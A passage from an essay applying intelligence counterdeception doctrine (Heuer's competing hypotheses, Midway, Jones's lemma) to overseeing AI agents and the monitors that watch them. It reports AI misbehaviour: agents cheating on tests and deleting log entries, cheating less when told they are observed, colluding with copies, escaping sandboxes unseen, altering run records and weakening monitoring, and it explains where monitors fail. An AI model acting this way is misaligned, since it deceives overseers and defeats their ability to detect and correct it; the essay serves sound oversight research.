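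The evidence is also limited in other ways. Each series in the main experiment had only ten games, so a win rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. Only GPT-4.1 played the version without a Jester. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Saad and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones may judge hidden roles better, though their game had no player who wanted to attract suspicion.

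### When an AI accuses someone

Many monitors pass their accusations to a person, who can overrule them even when they are correct. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied this with 2,040 people in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. Each person read one statement about someone's weekend plans and judged whether it was a lie, knowing that half of the statements were lies. The writer of a statement risked losing a bonus if the judge called it a lie.

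Some judges worked alone, some automatically saw an algorithm's verdict, and some could buy the verdict for £0.05. The table gives hit and false-alarm rates calculated from the published accusation rates.

| Who decided | Lies caught | Truths called lies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 16% | 23% | −0.3 |
| People who could buy the verdict | 33% | 31% | 0.0 |
| People who always saw the verdict | 37% | 24% | 0.4 |
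| The algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 0.9 |

People who worked alone rarely accused anyone, and their accusations were no more accurate than guesses. People who saw the algorithm's verdict caught more than twice as many lies, and their rate of false accusations barely changed. But their judgments kept less than half of the algorithm's ability to tell lies from truths, because they accepted 87% of its "truth" verdicts and only 40% of its "lie" verdicts.

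By contrast, the minority who paid for a verdict followed 85% of the algorithm's accusations, and 58% of them called the statement a lie. Among people who asked for a verdict but didn't receive one, only 28% made an accusation. So people who wanted the algorithm's help were not much more suspicious to begin with, but they became far more willing to make an accusation when it labeled a statement a lie. The algorithm may have made them feel less responsible for the accusation.

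A more confident AI may not persuade people either. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people verdicts with confidence levels from an invented lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the more accurate detector more closely, but they moved further from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it said someone was lying.

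*Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people using the better detector had a detection rate of 76%, compared with 90% for the detector alone. People using the weaker detector had a rate of 57%, about the same as its 54% alone. Part of the pattern may come from the answer scale. A very confident verdict is near one end, so anyone who disagrees even slightly has to move towards the middle. But the scale works the same way at both ends, so it can't explain why people resisted the detector's accusations more than its reassurances.

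Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and dislike accusing anyone falsely. Reluctance to accuse lowers accuracy when half of the statements are lies, but it can be wise when lies are rare. If only 1% of the statements in von Schenk's experiment had been lies, fewer than 2% of the algorithm's accusations would have been correct, so a person would have been right to overrule nearly all of them.

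These experiments involved accusations against people, who may suffer if a stranger calls them liars. Reviewers may feel less guilty about accusing an AI agent, and so accept a monitor's accusations more readily. But they might still overrule the monitor for other reasons, such as when stopping the agent would delay their own work.

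## What does counterdeception doctrine advise instead of general suspicion?

Counterdeception means detecting a deception, limiting its effect or turning it against the deceiver. According to *Cyber Counterdeception* (2014), a chapter from the American research organisation MITRE, William Harris coined the word in 1968 while brainstorming with Whaley. Writers on the subject suggest ways to examine particular evidence, and seldom tell a target simply to doubt more.

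### Heuer's verdict on the remedies

In his 1981 article, Heuer assessed three popular remedies for deception and proposed two of his own. He doubted that greater alertness would help much, since it can lead analysts to dismiss genuine evidence, and he was almost as doubtful about collecting more intelligence.

American agencies had spent years improving their technical means of collection, which helped them answer narrow questions but revealed little about what foreign leaders intended. Experiments also suggested that extra information usually makes people more confident but not more accurate, because they fit it into what they already believe. Heuer made an exception for information that clearly favours one explanation over another, but he doubted that realistic improvements in collection would supply enough of it to make much difference.

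Heuer viewed Ben-Zvi's proposal that analysts give more weight to specific warnings of an attack more favorably. He agreed that people usually err by rejecting new information too quickly, so the advice may be right on average, despite the extra false alarms. But an analyst can't use it to decide whether to abandon a particular assumption, such as the Israeli belief in 1973 that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies.

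He favoured aids to analysis and, for some problems, a special counterdeception staff. The aids included devil's advocates, competing teams of analysts and brainstorming across disciplines. He also suggested setting aside all earlier judgments and rethinking a problem from scratch, though he admitted that no experiment had shown that people can do this or that it helps. Above all, he wanted analysts to compare several explanations systematically, because people are poor at thinking of alternatives and tend to count evidence in favour of one explanation when it fits others just as well.

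### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer later turned this last idea into a procedure, which he set out in a 1999 chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, with help from people who have different backgrounds. For an overseer, these should include both deception and honest error.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
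3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to disprove it. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important pieces of evidence were wrong or misleading.
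7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Say what future observations would show that the conclusion was wrong.

The third step depends on what Heuer called diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause one. Analysts who fill in the matrix often find that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation also fits other explanations.

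In the first step, Heuer advised analysts to drop a hypothesis only when evidence contradicts it, not when evidence for it is merely lacking. This matters for deception because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence in plain view, so a lack of evidence is no reason to rule deception out before someone has searched for it systematically. This doesn't require general suspicion, since an analyst can keep a hypothesis on the list while thinking it unlikely. If a systematic search finds nothing, the analyst has grounds for rejecting it.

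The advice about missing evidence, which goes back to the 1981 article, is to ask what would be visible if the enemy were planning a certain operation, how likely it is that we would have seen it, and what follows if we haven't. People rarely ask these questions unprompted. In an experiment that Heuer cited, experts judged a diagram of the ways a system could fail. Those given a version with parts missing failed to notice gaps that should have been obvious.

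### A matrix for a result that looks too good

Suppose an AI agent trains a small model overnight and reports that it scores 96% on a test where earlier attempts scored about 80%. An expert has read the agent's method and ruled out a real improvement. That leaves four hypotheses:

- **Bug:** the scoring program marks wrong answers as right.
- **Luck:** this run happened to go unusually well.
- **Cheating:** the agent trained the model on the test's answers but did nothing to hide it.
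- **Deception:** the agent trained the model on the answers and concealed the fact.

In the matrix, a plus means we would expect the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and a minus means the evidence would be surprising.

| Evidence | Bug | Luck | Cheating | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 96% | + | + | + | + |
| Running the agent's training program again gave 95% | + | − | + | + |
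| The same scoring program gives the model 81% on new questions | − | + | + | + |
| A server record shows that the agent opened the answer file | − | − | + | + |
| The agent's own log doesn't mention opening the file | − | − | − | + |
| Number of minuses | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The 96% score worried the overseer, but it is consistent with every hypothesis, so the fourth step removes it. The repeat run is evidence against luck, and the new questions are evidence against a bug. Only the gap in the agent's log distinguishes cheating from deception.

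Deception ranks first with no minuses, partly because of a defect in the method. A sufficiently clever deceiver could have produced any evidence, so a vague deception hypothesis never gets a minus. Counting minuses therefore favours the explanation that Heuer had called almost impossible to disconfirm.

An overseer can replace general suspicion with a deception hypothesis specific enough for evidence to count against it. For example, if the agent deleted an entry from its log, a copy the server made before the deletion should still contain that entry. If the copy lacks it too, that counts against this version of the hypothesis and makes a fault in the logging software more plausible.

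A target may also suspect the wrong deception. McPherson (2010), in *Deception Recognition*, a US Naval War College paper, recalls that the American government accused Saddam Hussein of a decade of deception before it invaded Iraq in 2003. After his capture, he told an interrogator that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction, and that he had kept this secret to deter Iran from attacking. The Americans were right that he was deceiving people about his weapons, but wrong to think he was hiding an arsenal. A matrix with a single column for deception would not have distinguished hiding an arsenal from hiding the lack of one.

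### Does the method improve judgment?

Intelligence agencies in several countries teach analysis of competing hypotheses, but the evidence that it works is poor. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They gave a randomly chosen half of the analysts a half-day course and told them to use the method. The others received no training until after the experiment.

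The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, twelve facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he came from the Conda tribe, the most likely of the four.

| | Trained analysts | Untrained analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
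| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |

The training changed how the analysts worked but hardly changed how often they were right. It encouraged two good habits but apparently discouraged the use of base rates, which the trained analysts mostly ignored and on which Heuer's procedure gives no guidance. The trained analysts were also less consistent, as only 64% reached a final conclusion that matched their own matrix, while all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning could be checked did.

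Only one in five of the trained analysts followed the procedure's fifth step and relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues think was sensible because ignoring the supporting evidence discards information.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, looked at the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. The trained group was slightly less accurate than the untrained group, but adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

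Other tests of the method were not much more encouraging. Dhami and colleagues report that a 2008 study of 24 people found it reduced the pull of an initial belief on people with no experience of analysis, but not on those with experience, who had shown less of this bias to begin with. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) used sources of varying reliability, which is closer to an overseer's problem, and again found no advantage for people who used the method. *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (Whitesmith, 2022) likewise concludes that the method has no proven ability to reduce bias.

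These results count against the matrix as a way of calculating an answer. They are weaker evidence about the first step, listing the possible explanations, which may be the most useful one for detecting deception. In the British experiment, the instructions named all four tribes, so the analysts didn't have to think of possibilities themselves. They also knew that everything the captured man said was accurate, because he had taken a truth serum. Writing a list might still help an overseer who would otherwise have overlooked either a bug or deception.

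### A Bayesian version for detecting deception

Some critics worry that the method could help a deceiver. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) argues that it lets analysts ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence without first asking how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can exploit this by producing evidence that people associate with a plan but that the plan doesn't require.

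Their example is a country where inspectors detect krypton gas and treat it as a sign of uranium enrichment. (Krypton actually escapes when a country reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, but the reasoning is the same.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose the chance of a secret nuclear programme is 10% before the discovery, and that inspectors would find krypton 90% of the time if one exists. If they would find it only 5% of the time without a programme, the estimate rises to 67%. If the country has many pipelines and they would find it 60% of the time without a programme, the estimate rises only to 14%. A government might even release the gas deliberately to frighten its neighbours, much as Saddam Hussein hoped to frighten Iran.

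Stech and Elsässer therefore ask analysts for two numbers in each cell of the matrix: the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the chance if it is false. A computer program combines these with a starting estimate for each hypothesis. It also lists the observations that would change the conclusion most, so analysts know what to look for next.

In the example of the AI agent, the evidence has almost ruled out bugs and luck. Suppose that, before the overseer reads the agent's log, cheating is three times as likely as deception. A deceptive agent would remove the entry 90% of the time, and the log loses entries by accident 10% of the time. A missing entry is nine times as likely under deception, so it raises the chance of deception from 25% to 75%. But if the log loses 45% of its entries by accident, the chance rises only to 40%. The conclusion depends on how reliable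 the log is, which the overseer can check by testing it on ordinary work.

A single gap in the evidence may not show whether the cause is a fault or a trick. Stech and Elsässer call trouble with one source, such as a broken sensor or an informant who invents stories for money, "local deception", and a coordinated plan "global deception". For example, one photograph may not reveal whether fog or a smokescreen hid a ship. Over time, though, fog appears at random, while smoke tends to appear when there is something to hide.

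### Replaying the Battle of Midway

Stech and Elsässer tried out their version on the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to seize Midway, an American island in the Pacific, and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to retake it. But American codebreakers had worked out most of the plan. The US Navy used false radio traffic to make its carriers seem far away in the south-west Pacific, then ambushed the Japanese fleet and sank four carriers.

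Before the battle, Japanese planners considered three things the Americans might do. The table gives probabilities calculated from the evidence the Japanese navy had at each date.

| What the American carriers would do | Starting estimate | April 1942 | May 1942 | 3 June 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive after the invasion, taken by surprise | 70% | 69% | 29% | Under 2% |
| Stay away | 20% | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |
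| Wait near Midway in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

The change is dramatic, but the people who chose the evidence and estimated the probabilities knew how the battle had ended. Even if they tried to be fair, hindsight would make the useful clues stand out. The simple counts are much less impressive. With Heuer's original method, ten pieces of evidence favoured an ambush and seven opposed it, while nine favoured the plan's own assumption and nine opposed it. With the modified method, the counts were nine for and seven against the ambush, and eight for and nine against the assumption. A confident admiral might still have gone ahead after seeing either set of counts.

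Their list of warning signs also has a weakness. It treats the failure to detect American carriers near Midway as a sign that the Americans were hiding them. It also treats American radio traffic near Hawaii just before the battle as a sign that the Americans were revealing the truth in a suspicious way so that the Japanese would reject it. If silence and radio traffic from the same part of the ocean both count as signs of deception, an analyst can find such signs anywhere. Estimating how often each sign appears without deception should prevent this, if the estimates are honest.

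The Japanese had raised the correct hypothesis, an ambush, in their exercises before the battle. But they considered the possibilities one at a time, dismissed the problems or took half-measures, and never weighed all the evidence together. Admiral Yamamoto blamed "the victory disease", a belief that a run of successes excused the navy from dealing with its weaknesses. A better method of analysis may not help people who feel free to ignore its results.

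### Several independent channels

Jones's lemma, named after R. V. Jones, holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information. The CIA's 1980 collection of deception maxims adds that the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the story. An overseer's ability to detect deception therefore depends on how many channels the suspect does not control.

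Suppose a deceiver has an 80% chance of keeping any one channel from contradicting its story, and an honest agent has a 5% chance of an innocent discrepancy in each channel. The overseer flags a case if any channel contradicts the agent's story.

| Independent channels | Deceptions flagged | Honest cases flagged | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 49% | 14% | 1.0 |
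| 10 | 89% | 40% | 1.5 |

Extra channels produce more false alarms, just as extra suspicion does, but they also improve the overseer's ability to distinguish deception from honesty, which a lower threshold can't do. With ten channels, the overseer could reduce false alarms by requiring two or three contradictions before raising a flag. The calculation assumes that success in one channel doesn't help the deceiver in another. If all ten channels draw on the same doctored file, they provide no more evidence than one would.

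This helps reconcile Jones with Heuer's doubts about collecting more intelligence. Ten more reports from the same informant may only increase confidence in his story, while a single photograph from a source he can't influence may disprove it.

Jones also suggested looking at a suspicious channel in more and less detail, and checking how much the data vary as well as whether the average looks normal. A forger may get the average right but forget that real measurements scatter. He advised targets of deception to run experiments that force an opponent to reveal something, as the Americans did before the Battle of Midway. They suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway Island, so they had its garrison report by radio that it was short of fresh water. A Japanese message soon mentioned that AF was short of water.

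Stech and Elsässer think Japan could have run a similar experiment by pretending to attack towards New Guinea or Australia in late May. If the American carriers really were in the south-west Pacific, they should have responded. The idea is attractive because a fleet's radio messages are much easier to imitate than its aircraft. But Japan would have had to spare some ships, and the test might have been inconclusive, since real carriers could also have stayed out of a fight.

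### Looking for things that don't fit

Whaley thought that every deception creates the clues needed to detect it. According to *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016), the reasoning is that a deceiver has to hide something real and show something false in its place, and never does either perfectly. A deception should therefore contain at least two incongruities, one in what the deceiver hides and one in what it shows. *Cyber Counterdeception* notes that some writers trace this approach to Jones, who developed it partly by thinking about practical jokes.

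The American deception before Midway had both kinds. Radio messages placed the carriers in the south-west Pacific, but nobody saw a carrier there after 17 May, and there was nothing obvious for carriers to do there. Meanwhile, American aircraft and submarines from Midway were searching further out than usual, which made little sense if the Americans expected no attack there.

Whaley's rule is hard to test, because a deception without any incongruities would go undetected and so never enter the historical record. Even if the rule holds, people may not collect the clues in time or be able to tell them from the oddities of honest behaviour. Whaley's own survey found that warnings were plentiful and that deceivers still succeeded at a very high rate. Jones and Whaley thought the detective had the advantage, while Scot Macdonald, cited in *Cyber Counterdeception*, thinks that new technologies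 and channels generally help the deceiver.

Porter argues that the rule fails for attacks on computer networks. A burglar leaves fibres and footprints, but an intruder on a network can delete records of his actions, work from a previous victim's machine and plant evidence that points to someone else. Investigators are often left with an interpretation of events rather than a physical trace. An analyst with long experience of ordinary deception may even do worse, because he expects clues that might not exist.

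The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures illustrates his concern. The FBI blamed North Korea, and some technical evidence supported that. Sceptics could reply that other hackers had planted the evidence to frame the North Koreans. The attackers hardly needed to hide their tracks, since everyone knew such evidence is easy to fake. Here too, general suspicion may help a deceiver by making good evidence seem no more reliable than bad evidence.

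Porter advises looking for facts that are hard to fake. He asks how many people an operation would have needed, who could have paid them and whether they could have kept it secret. If a supposed band of amateurs works full-time for months, recovers quickly when defenders shut it out and never makes any money, it is probably not amateur. This is still a search for incongruities, but the clues exist only where the deceiver would find them hard to remove, so Porter seems to have narrowed Whaley's rule rather than refuted it.

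Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist who contributed to the 1980 report by Daniel and colleagues, thought strategic deceptions were too unusual to predict from statistics about past cases. He proposed instead that people with a gift for understanding others should judge whether the available information forms a logical and believable story. They might notice when an opponent's behaviour makes no sense for the character it claims to have. But deceivers work hardest on being believable. In Whaley's ten cases of captured plans, the targets found the forgeries more believable than the real documents.

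### Deciding when deception is worth investigating

No overseer can do all this for every case. The sixth step of *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests when to take deception seriously. It tells analysts to put themselves in the position of the other side's planner and consider the motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits. They should also ask whether the other side knows about their main sources and could have manipulated them. Trainers have since developed these questions into a checklist, which MacDonald (2017), in *Deception Detection*, describes as a technique in its own right. Its usual headings are:

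- **Motive, opportunity and means.** What would the suspect gain by deceiving us, does it have a way to reach us, and is it capable of doing so?
- **Past practice.** Has it, or anyone like it, deceived people in this way before?
- **Manipulability of sources.** Which of our sources could it control or influence?
- **Evaluation of evidence.** How accurate is each important report, and do independent sources support it?

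In the test-score example, the agent might have had a motive if its training rewarded high scores. It had an opportunity because it could reach the answers, and it had the means to hide any cheating because it could edit its own log. It could not edit the server's record, so under the checklist the overseer should trust that record over the log and look for more evidence that the agent could not edit.

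The first two headings can do harm if people take them for proof. The KGB had a motive to send the CIA a false defector, an opportunity, the means and a long record of similar tricks, so Yuri Nosenko would have looked guilty under both headings. But these headings show only that deception is possible, which is nearly always true of a capable opponent. The questions about sources and evidence are more useful because the answers can also clear a suspect. The CIA's investigators went wrong on these questions when they treated agreement between Nosenko and other sources as a sign of a plot.

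### Who should do the work

Heuer thought that individual analysts should normally consider deception for themselves, with the help of methods such as the matrix. Some questions were too big for that, such as whether the Soviet Union had misled the United States about its missiles during arms negotiations. No single analyst could make the strongest case both for and against, and Heuer doubted that anyone would work out the less popular case without strong organisational support. He therefore suggested a separate staff to present the case for deception, as a kind of insurance.

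He did not want this staff to become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate, presumably because colleagues soon learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. He was encouraged by the counterintelligence staffs that already worked alongside the people who recruited spies. But the CIA's counterintelligence staff had done great harm under James Angleton. A staff that exists to find deception has an incentive to keep finding it. It would be safer if the same people also had to make the case for honest error, and if someone counted their false alarms.

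McPherson wanted military commanders to have small cells of people trained to recognise deception. He pointed out that the armed forces have much more guidance on how to deceive than on how to avoid being deceived. He suggested that such cells might have prevented the invasion of Iraq, but that seems optimistic, because they would have had to find evidence that Iraq's weapons were gone and then persuade leaders who already believed the opposite.

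*Cyber Counterdeception* quotes another proposal, for a cell that plans a deception from the enemy's point of view and then checks whether the evidence matches. This may help even if the enemy isn't deceiving anyone, because it can reveal plans the analysts had overlooked.

Counterdeception includes responding to deceptions as well as detecting them. Harris (1973), in *On Countering Strategic Deception*, described a capability to "detect, neutralize and undermine" foreign deceptions. He found no public sign that the United States had one, though he admitted that the public record was unclear, and he did not address how to organise it. Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz addressed that question in their 2007 book *Counterdeception Principles and Applications for National Security*, which treats counterdeception as both analysis and operations. It advises analysts to know themselves, their adversary,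 the situation and their channels. Operations then limit the damage or exploit the deception.

A target may be able to neutralise a false report just by ignoring it, but it can exploit the report only by letting the deceiver keep thinking it worked. Britain did something similar with the German agents it controlled during the Second World War. McPherson warns planners that discovery of their deception could end in disaster because the target could exploit it in this way.

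Exploiting a discovered deception has its own risks. The target must keep its discovery secret and may have to act fooled, which can mean accepting some losses. It must also be sure that it has understood the deception correctly. A target that believes it has seen through a trick may be doing what the deceiver wanted, as the Germans did at the Gothic Line.

### Few tests against a live deceiver

Most of these tools have not been tested in published research against an opponent trying to defeat them. The experiments on competing hypotheses had no deceiver, and the Midway study replayed a deception whose outcome everyone knew. Sarbin's proposal and Heuer's hopes for a counterdeception staff were predictions. *Cyber Counterdeception* reports finding little earlier research on its subject beyond a few works on detecting attempts to trick people into giving away access, and no accounts of exercises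 in which defenders practised counterdeception.

Counterdeception doctrine recommends war games, in which one team deceives and the other tries to detect the deception. Analysts can also practise on old cases, as investigators of fraud and art forgery do. Old cases require fewer resources, but the deceiver in an old case can't change its methods when the overseer does. If an overseer starts comparing logs with server records, a live opponent may stop leaving discrepancies between them, and only a live test would show whether the comparison still helps.

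Such a test should include plenty of honest cases. A team that knows its opponent is deceiving it in every round will learn to see deception everywhere, and its success rate won't show how often it raises false alarms. The test should also give one group of overseers the new method and another group the same information without it. Otherwise any improvement might come from the extra information, or from the overseers having been told to look for deception.

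## Which lessons carry over from war and espionage to AI oversight?

Counterdeception doctrine has seldom been tested against a live deceiver. AI researchers can train a deceptive model for this purpose, which no army could do with its enemy. At a workshop in February 2026, researchers ranked about 30 ideas for testing lie detectors. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), the top-ranked idea was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task without setting off a monitor, while the other team runs the monitor and may question the model. However, other differences between AI oversight and war or espionage help the deceiver, so overseers can't adopt the doctrine unchanged.

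### What favours the overseer

An overseer can run an AI agent again from the same starting point with a single detail changed, which the CIA could not do with Nosenko's defection. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempts models to cheat, adding one sentence which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it directly tests whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching.

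An overseer can also question several copies of a model separately, as detectives question suspects. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence of truth than agreement between people, because identical copies may invent the same false story without coordinating. Copies may also protect each other. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes a model, trained by the research organisation FAR.AI, that judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved those in which a copy of itself had helped with biological weapons. Nothing in the transcripts named their author, so the model must have recognised its own writing.

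Reading a model's internal states has no good parallel in espionage. The polygraph, which the CIA used on Nosenko and Ames, measures signs of stress rather than what a person knows. FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal. An interviewer who reads only the model's answers may miss the goal but might still find it in the model's activations.

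Overseers can retrain a model too. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that made models' written reasoning more useful to monitors, and largely restored that usefulness in models whose reasoning had become hard to read. But some kinds of retraining help a deceptive model. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers*, cite evidence that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning often teaches it to hide them, so they advise developers to be careful about training a model against the same monitor they rely on to catch it later.

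The last advantage is that developers can measure how suspicious a monitor is. Heuer reported that nobody could establish objectively whether American analysts were too suspicious, but a developer can give a monitor thousands of honest records and count its false alarms. The evaluation organisation METR suggests in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that such measurements could show how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

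### What favours the AI

Language models learn from public text, which probably includes the standard histories of deception and many papers about monitors. This may matter less than it seems, since Germany deceived Britain despite Britain's own expertise in deception.

Feedback from training is probably a bigger advantage. A wartime double agent seldom learned which of his reports had aroused suspicion. A model in training may receive a score after every attempt, and if misbehaviour that a monitor misses earns a higher score, training will favour it. The model doesn't have to plan this or know that a monitor exists. Developers can create this pressure by accident, for example by letting the grader see the model's private reasoning along with its answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several ways reasoning may stop being informative.

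Running many copies of an AI can help either the AI or its overseer. If a thousand copies each attempt sabotage once and a monitor catches 99% of attempts, about ten will succeed. That favours the AI if a single success does lasting damage. But the overseer also receives about 990 warnings, and because the copies are identical, one confirmed case is evidence about all of them. The AI gains more from volume if it misbehaves rarely, because the overseer must then search for sabotage in a large amount of honest work.

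*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. If Claude's review had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find the four real incidents.

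The search covered one kind of misconduct and could find only what the scans recognised, so it doesn't show how common deception is. Random sampling can set an upper limit on that. If people thoroughly examine *n* randomly chosen cases and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that its share is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence, ruling out a share above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean cases, and ruling out a share above one in 100 million takes about 300 million. The base rate of very rare deception will therefore stay unknown, so an overseer can't calculate how likely a flagged case is to involve deception.

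### Are an AI's channels really independent?

Jones's advice to use many channels seems well suited to AI, since an overseer can compare an agent's outputs, actions, reasoning and internal states. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better in practical settings than those that see only its actions. Each further channel adds more if it catches deceptions that the others miss.

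In the table, every channel misses 20% of deceptions. The middle column assumes that these misses are unrelated. The right-hand column assumes that one deception in ten fools every channel, perhaps because the same monitor reads all the channels, and that the other misses are unrelated.

| Channels | Deceptions that all channels miss, if independent | Deceptions that all channels miss, with a shared weakness |
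|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 10% |

With the shared weakness, the third and fourth channels are almost useless, although each looks as good as the others when tested alone.

Outputs, actions and reasoning probably share weaknesses, because the same AI produces all three and one language model often reads them all. A monitor that makes excuses for copies of itself would do so in every channel. Probes are a better complement, because a probe is too simple to have goals or sympathies that a deceiver could appeal to. FAR.AI also expects ordinary training to put less pressure on a model's internal states than on its outputs, and thinks a model can't easily suppress representations it needs for its work. FAR.AI develops such tools, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it admits that researchers know too little about how probes behave in unfamiliar settings.

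Overseers can test whether two channels fail independently by planting known deceptions and counting how many get past both. If each channel misses 20% of them, about 4% getting past both suggests the errors are close to independent, while nearly 20% means the second channel is redundant. An intelligence agency could rarely run this test on its informants. The best evidence to pair with any of the four channels may still be something the AI doesn't produce, such as a server record or a customer's own account of whether the repair worked.

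### How far overseers can trust written reasoning

A wartime intelligence service would have greatly valued an enemy planner's private notes. AI overseers have something similar in the reasoning that models write as they work, but only if the model writes down the thinking that matters. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful monitoring into a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. Monitoring can fail at any of the five.

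This channel weakens most when a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down, or can control what appears in its written reasoning. Leading models still had little such control in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which described this as reassuring.

By December monitoring had become more difficult, as AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no model AISI had tested before got beyond problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, but had difficulty doing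 so over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers asked for the omissions, the result doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs there. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that watching actions will make up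 for uninformative reasoning.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how each stage of building a model affects its ability to reason without writing and its control over what it writes. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can give it more control over what it writes, and so can training on text that other models produced. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

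This is awkward because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking better prediction to less monitorable chains of thought, and wants every leading company to publish its own figures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

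Developers can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor through training that seems harmless. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) trained models to reason about mathematics in the style of a particular character. The models then revealed less of their reasoning on other tasks, though they were still easier to monitor on tasks that required a lot of reasoning.

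Written reasoning is still valuable, even in GPT-6 Astra, the model that has done most to cause this debate. OpenAI reported that monitors had become markedly less able to use Astra's reasoning. Astra's agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. But in those cases they wrote openly about what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. Jordan Taylor, the first-named author of AISI's technical report, personally thinks overseers can usually catch deliberate misbehaviour at present but may be "playing on easy-mode".

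An overseer should therefore treat incriminating reasoning as strong evidence of sabotage, and give clean reasoning more weight when the sabotage would be hard to plan without writing. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being a saboteur, and an honest agent's reasoning always looks clean. If the sabotage takes so much planning that 80% of saboteurs would reveal it in their written reasoning, clean reasoning lowers the estimate to about 2%. If the sabotage is simple enough that only 20% would reveal it, the estimate falls only to about 8%. As models learn to do more without writing, more tasks will move from the first group to the second.

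### Fitting the rest of the doctrine to AI

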